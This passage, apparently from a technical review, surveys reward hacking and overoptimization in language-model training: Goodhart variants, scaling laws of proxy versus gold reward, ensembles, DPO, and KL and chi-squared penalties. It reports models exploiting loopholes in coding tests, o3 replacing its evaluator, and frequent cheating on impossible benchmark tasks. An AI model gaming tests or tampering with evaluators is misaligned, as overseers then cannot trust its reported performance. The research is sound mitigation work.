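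Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. A reward model trained on answers of a few hundred words might learn that longer is better and still reward length at ten thousand words. The true reward can then fall steeply. The coding agent's last hours are an example, since trading security for speed was worthwhile only while there was plenty of security. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as especially worrying because an optimizer's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

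In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy without improving the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises its score without changing its quality. The true reward falls only if the intervention also does damage, for instance by burying the useful part of the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct changes to the measure as causal Goodhart, such as a teacher altering test scores. OpenAI's o3 did much the same when it replaced its evaluator.

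Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits selection on the proxy to pursue its own goals. How far the true reward falls depends on those goals. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that the models in their experiments were not powerful enough for adversarial Goodhart, and cautioned that their scaling laws might break down once models were.

The second premise is therefore false for ordinary independent noise, often true outside the range where the proxy was accurate, and true in the resource model if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The direction of the error also matters. A checker that rejects some good answers wastes reward, whereas one that accepts bad answers gives a policy something to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models with 4 billion parameters on deliberately degraded checkers and compared them with models trained on the exact reward.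 One optimistic checker lowered true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second was hacked even more.

### A good enough optimizer reaches them

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of the third premise in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. They trained agents of different capability on each reward, mainly by varying neural network size over two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, abruptly in four of those cases.

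In one traffic task, a learned policy controlled a car joining a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

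Pan and colleagues checked four environments for correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and this was the only one where it was negative. Agents also exploited proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward.

Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward even when agents were trained on a proxy. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

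Pan and colleagues also varied other sources of capability. With another proxy reward for Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. In traffic control, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. Because each task used a single training algorithm, the experiments compared agents of different capability rather than different optimizers. They are evidence that a wider search finds more exploits, but they don't show that every optimizer finds them.

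Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) repeated the test on language models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass in three illegitimate ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests measured the true reward. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

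Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward at about step 180 of training. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the third, which then accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. When they switched to the complete tests, the share of hacked solutions fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

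A simpler test in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a fake reward and tracked how often answers contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the reward sooner than models that didn't, but both ended near the maximum. This fits the idea that a less capable learner finds the same exploit later.

The gridworld experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* fit this argument less well. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. In one task, the models should have avoided a shortcut even when no supervisor was present to penalize it. The smallest models ended with a hidden reward near zero. At 14 billion parameters, the hidden reward reached about 25, compared with an observed reward of about 40, although those runs stopped before they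 had fully converged. The exploit persisted at every size, but the largest model also earned the highest hidden reward.

In a version of the boat race, the models moved back and forth over one arrow tile for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned close to 50 on both. The highest-scoring policy was the intended one, but training never found it, so a better optimizer would have reduced the hacking in this case. The researchers tried several changes to the training procedure, including credit for individual steps and a bonus for more random choices. A small bonus did not affect the exploit, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

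Comparisons of finished models give mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could not pass honestly, and generally found more cheating among more capable models. GPT-5, the strongest it tested, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests, though no model eliminated the gap. The tasks may explain the difference, since a capable model can pass SpecBench's visible tests by building what the designers asked for, but can pass ImpossibleBench's tests only by cheating. The models also differ in how they were trained, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of capability.

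### A limit that training may not reach

The third premise is about what happens as optimization becomes complete, and real training may stop well before that. When the coding agent spends nine hours on speed, it earns 95% of the highest possible proxy reward, and its true reward is still no lower than at the start. Almost all the harm occurs as it gains the last 5%. Also, training reinforces an exploit only if the policy samples it and the reward favours it, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out for models that act as judges.

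The training method can also affect how long an exploit lasts. In several cases in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, exploits that models learned through reinforcement learning lasted longer than the same exploits learned by imitating another model's outputs.

The argument must therefore also assume that training will continue until it reaches the harmful policies. Its defenders can reply that developers want stronger optimizers, because weak ones also miss good solutions, and that each improvement brings training closer to the limit. They can add that developers cannot tell from the proxy reward when to stop. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the true pass rate began to fall about 60 steps before hacking became sustained, while the proxy pass rate went on to reach 0.86.

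## What the measurements of overoptimization show

Experiments can measure how soon a wrong reward does harm, but only if they track the true reward throughout training, and paying people to judge that many answers is too expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's scores. Most later measurements of overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, use some version of this design.

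### A gold reward model in place of people

The large model, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and scored 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. The starting policy's average score is zero by definition, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

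One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on individual questions are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge".

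### Two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-n, the average gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried did worse.

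*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) explains the square root. Suppose training reweights answers by $e^{tr}$, as the best policy under a KL penalty does, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $t$ is small. The average true reward changes by about $t$ times the covariance of the two rewards, while the KL divergence is about $t^2/2$ times the variance of the proxy reward. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the divergence. The next term in the expansion is proportional to the divergence, which gives the same form as the best-of-n curve.

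Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, as its score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, with height $\beta d$ at that value of $d$.

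Suppose, for example, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
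| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0 |

Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per question. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, so the amount of sampling required is enough to protect best-of-n from the worst of the decline. Whatever the coefficients, the gain disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaks under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

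Both formulas allow only one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward from best-of-n and similar sampling methods changes direction at most once as optimization increases.

### The same proxy under different optimizers

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Under PPO without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

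The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. PPO at first needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reaches a higher gold peak. So the choice of optimizer affected how much true reward could be gained from the same wrong proxy.

Gao and colleagues trained with several strengths of the widely used KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The researchers therefore used no penalty in their other experiments. They also warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Lambert, by contrast, writes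 that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence.

PPO's limit on each update also slows divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues report that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. Of their findings, this one most supports the idea that the optimizer can limit reward hacking, but the evidence for it is thin. They used one set of PPO settings throughout, so they did not test the effect of changing only the limit on each update.

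Policy size made little difference to overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which larger networks often exploited flawed rewards more. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the finding that size made little difference rests on only two policy sizes.

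### Improving the proxy

Changes to the proxy had clearer effects. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly under both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest fall in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak for reinforcement learning from 55 to 403 nats and about doubles its height, from 1.48 to 3.01.

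Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart (noise in the proxy) and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart (answers unlike those the proxy was trained on). On this reading, larger reward models overoptimize less because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

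Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained at least 97% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. With noisy labels, the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well.

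Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper bound in a simplified model, where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy's only information about the rewards comes from $M$ comparisons, and its expected KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$, its expected gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

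where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for every optimizer. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the ceiling, and doubling the ceiling then takes roughly the fourth power of the number of relevant comparisons. Real reward models are less restricted, because they can generalize from the answers they have seen to similar ones, which independent draws rule out.

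Another option is to combine several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

Using the lowest score helps because a bad answer then earns a high reward only if all five proxies overrate it. Coste and colleagues used open models. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

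With best-of-n at n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The two cautious combinations showed no overoptimization, but the plain average overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which lowered the gold score considerably. The ensembles with the small penalty remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

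Gao and colleagues' account of the penalty can explain the difference. If a strong penalty mainly acts like early stopping, it prevents the later gains as well as the later damage. With an ensemble, more of the later gains are real, so the policy can safely move further.

It is hard to tell in advance which proxy will stay accurate under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust. But in one of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, best-of-n did not overoptimize the member with the highest error, though it did overoptimize others.

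### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference policy. The policy then acts as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy.

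Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, the models' win rate first rose and then fell as they moved further from the reference model. Runs that were allowed to move far from the reference often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

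Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their curve did. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as the square root of the divergence grows, but they don't show which formula is right.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to overoptimization. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy.

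Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization in these methods to gaps in the data. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. One comparison favours A over B, another favours B over A, and none includes C. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B half the time each has the same loss as one that gives each 1% of the time and C the other 98%. Which of these policies training produces therefore depends on the optimizer. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

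The form of the loss made some difference. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Under the same settings, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimization. However, switching from DPO to IPO changes the objective, not the optimizer.

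### Newer models and repeated training

All these experiments except Aouad and colleagues' used models that are now old. Later studies mostly find the same rise and fall, but with complications.

Developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of doing this. If $k$ rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. With the numbers used above, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 7.39$ from 1.48 to 3.53.

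Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, retraining the reward model each round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had diverged more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best.

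The formula also predicts that each extra round adds less, but the experiment does not test this prediction closely. The most reliable procedure restarted each round from the original policy, whereas the formula assumes each round continues from the previous one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, they found it hard to recover from earlier overoptimization.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing. The policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned from fresh pairs of their own stories with an online version of DPO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. In one run, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise comparisons) and then fell to 501. Larger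 judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had different training, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Even among the reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

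With a reasoning judge, larger policies also peaked sooner. The gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, about step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end of the 460 steps for the two smallest. This could be consistent with Gao and colleagues' seemingly contrary result on policy size, because they compared peaks by KL divergence, not by step.

Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of the term that keeps the policy near its reference. The peak gold rating was 357 at the strongest setting and 1,122 at the weakest, though it did not rise with every reduction in strength. The strongest setting apparently kept the policy from making most of the available gains. The runs were short, so the weakest setting might still have led to overoptimization later.

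High gold ratings in that study did not guarantee good writing. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. This kind of experiment can detect only errors that the gold model and the proxy don't share. Here, both came from the same family of models, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues had likewise warned that their method leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

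Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by using repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated the two coefficients of their curve from 30% of the items, then predicted how the human rating of the rest would change as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. Including the second coefficient reduced the prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset. However, their main tests stop at a divergence of 0.1 nats and some extend to 0.2, about the divergence of best-of-2, so the result covers only the very start of the curve. In a small test with DPO, the policy achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence, as measured by a separate reward model.

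There is good evidence that, for current models, the true reward can rise and then fall, and that better reward models delay the fall. The exact formulas are less certain. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealized KL-penalized policy but trained no policies, and Raychev and colleagues consider their own KL data too heavily processed to support a precise curve. Neither study tests Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula on the kind of training used for today's strongest models.

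### What each side can conclude

People who think the reward must be corrected can point to the same decline under PPO, best-of-n and DPO. Larger proxies, more comparisons and ensembles all raised the gold score that optimization could reach, whereas the explicit KL penalty mostly determined where along the same curve a run ended. Proxy and gold scores were also related in a similar way under PPO and best-of-n, which suggests that the proxy's errors matter more than the optimization method.

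In most of these experiments, the true reward rose substantially before it fell, so stopping near the peak would have produced a better policy than the initial one, even with an uncorrected proxy. PPO's higher peak gold reward also shows that the optimizer can affect how much a run improves the policy.

In practice, the peak is hard to find. The formulas give its position only when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known, and Gao and colleagues estimated both from gold scores, which developers don't have in ordinary training. Developers could use human ratings of a sample of outputs instead, but these ratings add new information about the true reward, so the optimizer would no longer be limiting reward hacking on its own.

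## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

The usual protection against overoptimization is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping. The formula for the best policy under it helps explain which exploits the penalty can prevent.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the penalized objective into a single average:

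$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right].$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers $y$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the policy in Korbak and colleagues' formula, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, and the objective becomes

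$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The earlier example had a correct answer (proxy reward 1, starting probability 0.2), an exploit (proxy reward 5, starting probability one in a million) and a wrong answer (proxy reward 0). The formula gives these probabilities:

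| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.01% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 64.3% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| 0.41 | 69.7% | 6.0% | 24.3% |
| 0.33 | 47.4% | 43.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 0.001% |

Only the correct answer has any true reward, so the first column of percentages is also the expected true reward. It peaks at about 0.70, near $\beta = 0.41$. A stronger penalty leaves too many wrong answers, and a weaker one makes the exploit too common. No value of $\beta$ brings the expected true reward close to 1, even though a policy that always answers correctly would be only 1.6 nats from the reference policy.

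The exploit becomes more likely than the correct answer when $\beta$ falls below the difference in their proxy rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. Here that threshold is $4/\log(200{,}000)$, or about 0.33. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would only fall to 0.21. If it scored 9 instead of 5, the threshold would double to 0.66. The threshold is proportional to the difference in reward but depends on rarity only through a logarithm, so a KL penalty works well against rare exploits with modest scores and poorly against exploits with very high scores.

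Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. At $\beta = 0.2$, before normalization, the evidence multiplies the exploit's probability by about 72 billion and the correct answer's by about 148, so the exploit ends up far more likely than the correct answer even from a prior of one in a million.

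This reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. At $\beta = 0.2$ the target itself is bad, because an optimizer that matched it perfectly would produce the exploit almost every time. Korbak and colleagues also give a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Real models trained without it lose fluency and variety, and always giving the top-scoring answer would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. Developers may therefore want a KL penalty for reasons other than preventing reward hacking, and its strength may suit those reasons better.

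### When extreme errors are not rare enough

How much protection the penalty gives depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They compare light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

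In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, so both are light-tailed. Multiplying a standard normal distribution by $e^{x/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $1/\beta$, so the best policy raises both the true reward and the error by $1/\beta$, at a divergence of $1/\beta^2$ nats. Weakening the penalty therefore still increases the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if both parts are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

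Now suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. Under the reference policy, an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million answers. A new policy could produce such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Those answers add at least $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ to the average proxy reward. The divergence is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010,$$

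or about 0.01 nats. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would cost about 10 nats.

The policy can get a similar gain at a lower divergence by producing larger errors less often. Producing errors above 10 million once in a million answers also adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, but the divergence is only about 0.00002 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, any average proxy reward can be reached at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They extended the result to language models that receive one reward for a finished text. No value of $\beta$ prevents this, because $Z$ is infinite in the heavy-tailed case and there is no best policy.

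The true reward doesn't increase. The new policy gives the usual answers 99.9% of the time, and if the error is independent of quality, the remaining 0.1% are of average quality. Even without independence, a policy that barely diverges from the reference can't raise a light-tailed true reward by much. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, though the term means only that training achieves no more than leaving the model alone.

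The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing, and the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed limit. They argue informally that once the proxy reward is large, such a run can increase it more easily by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse, rather than by hacking less often.

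The problem also arises without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues analysed a rule that accepts only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent and the tails meet slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold eventually returns the expected true reward to its starting level when the error is heavy-tailed, but increases it without limit when the error is light-tailed.

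To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

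Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for such a large divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a better one.

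Light-tailed errors alone don't make a proxy safe. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which the theorem for light-tailed, independent errors rules out. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors in reward models depend on quality, so that features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. A proxy can still be unsafe even if its error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is noisy only for mediocre answers, so selecting hard for high proxy scores mostly picks mediocre answers that scored well by luck.

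A bounded reward removes the heavy tail. With a pass-or-fail check, the best policy keeps the starting ratio of correct answers to undetected exploits. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares, cutting off large values introduces a new error, because gains and losses beyond the cutoff no longer affect the agent's reward.

### A penalty that grows faster with rarity

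Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1% contributes about 0.09 to the average in the KL divergence and 100 to the average in the χ² divergence. Raising a correct answer's probability from 20% to 60% contributes 0.66 and 1.8. A χ² penalty therefore lets the policy favour answers that were already fairly common, but strongly discourages it from favouring rare ones.

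Penalizing χ² divergence also helps with the heavy-tailed error above. Moving 0.1% of the probability beyond 10,000 gives a χ² divergence of about 100, and so does moving one millionth beyond 10 million. The penalty therefore no longer vanishes as the policy moves probability further into the tail, but it would still vanish if the tail were heavier than $1/t^2$.

*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for this kind of penalty. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ under the reference policy. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under that policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can't raise the average of such an error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting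 the largest possible contribution of the error leaves

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true reward must have risen by at least $(1.8 - 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75$ standard deviations. If the proxy gain then reaches 2.5 at a divergence of 25, the lower bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the true reward has improved.

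The right-hand side is zero at the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes it can't have less true reward than the reference policy. In that sense, the penalty provably avoids reward hacking without correcting the reward. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the maximum of the bound may be zero. It also requires knowing or estimating $r$, which takes some information about the true reward.

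For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* penalizes divergence from the reference policy in the states the agent visits, not only in its choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each choice looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The divergence between visited states can't be calculated directly, so the method estimates it from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' states apart. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

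The experiments compared several penalties on five tasks. The table shows median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
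| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalized policy in the table avoided the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The χ² penalty recovered most of the available gain in glucose control but very little in pandemic policy, where a policy close to the reference couldn't do much better than the reference. For the chatbot, where the penalty applies to answers, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. These results use the best penalty strength in each case. Finding it requires the true reward, which developers usually lack, but the χ² penalty on visited states did well over a wider range of strengths.

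Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this guarantee is weak against the worst true reward that would fit the assumed correlation. They train the policy against that worst case directly. Their bound is tighter because the part of the policy's movement that raises the proxy is no longer available to raise the error:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

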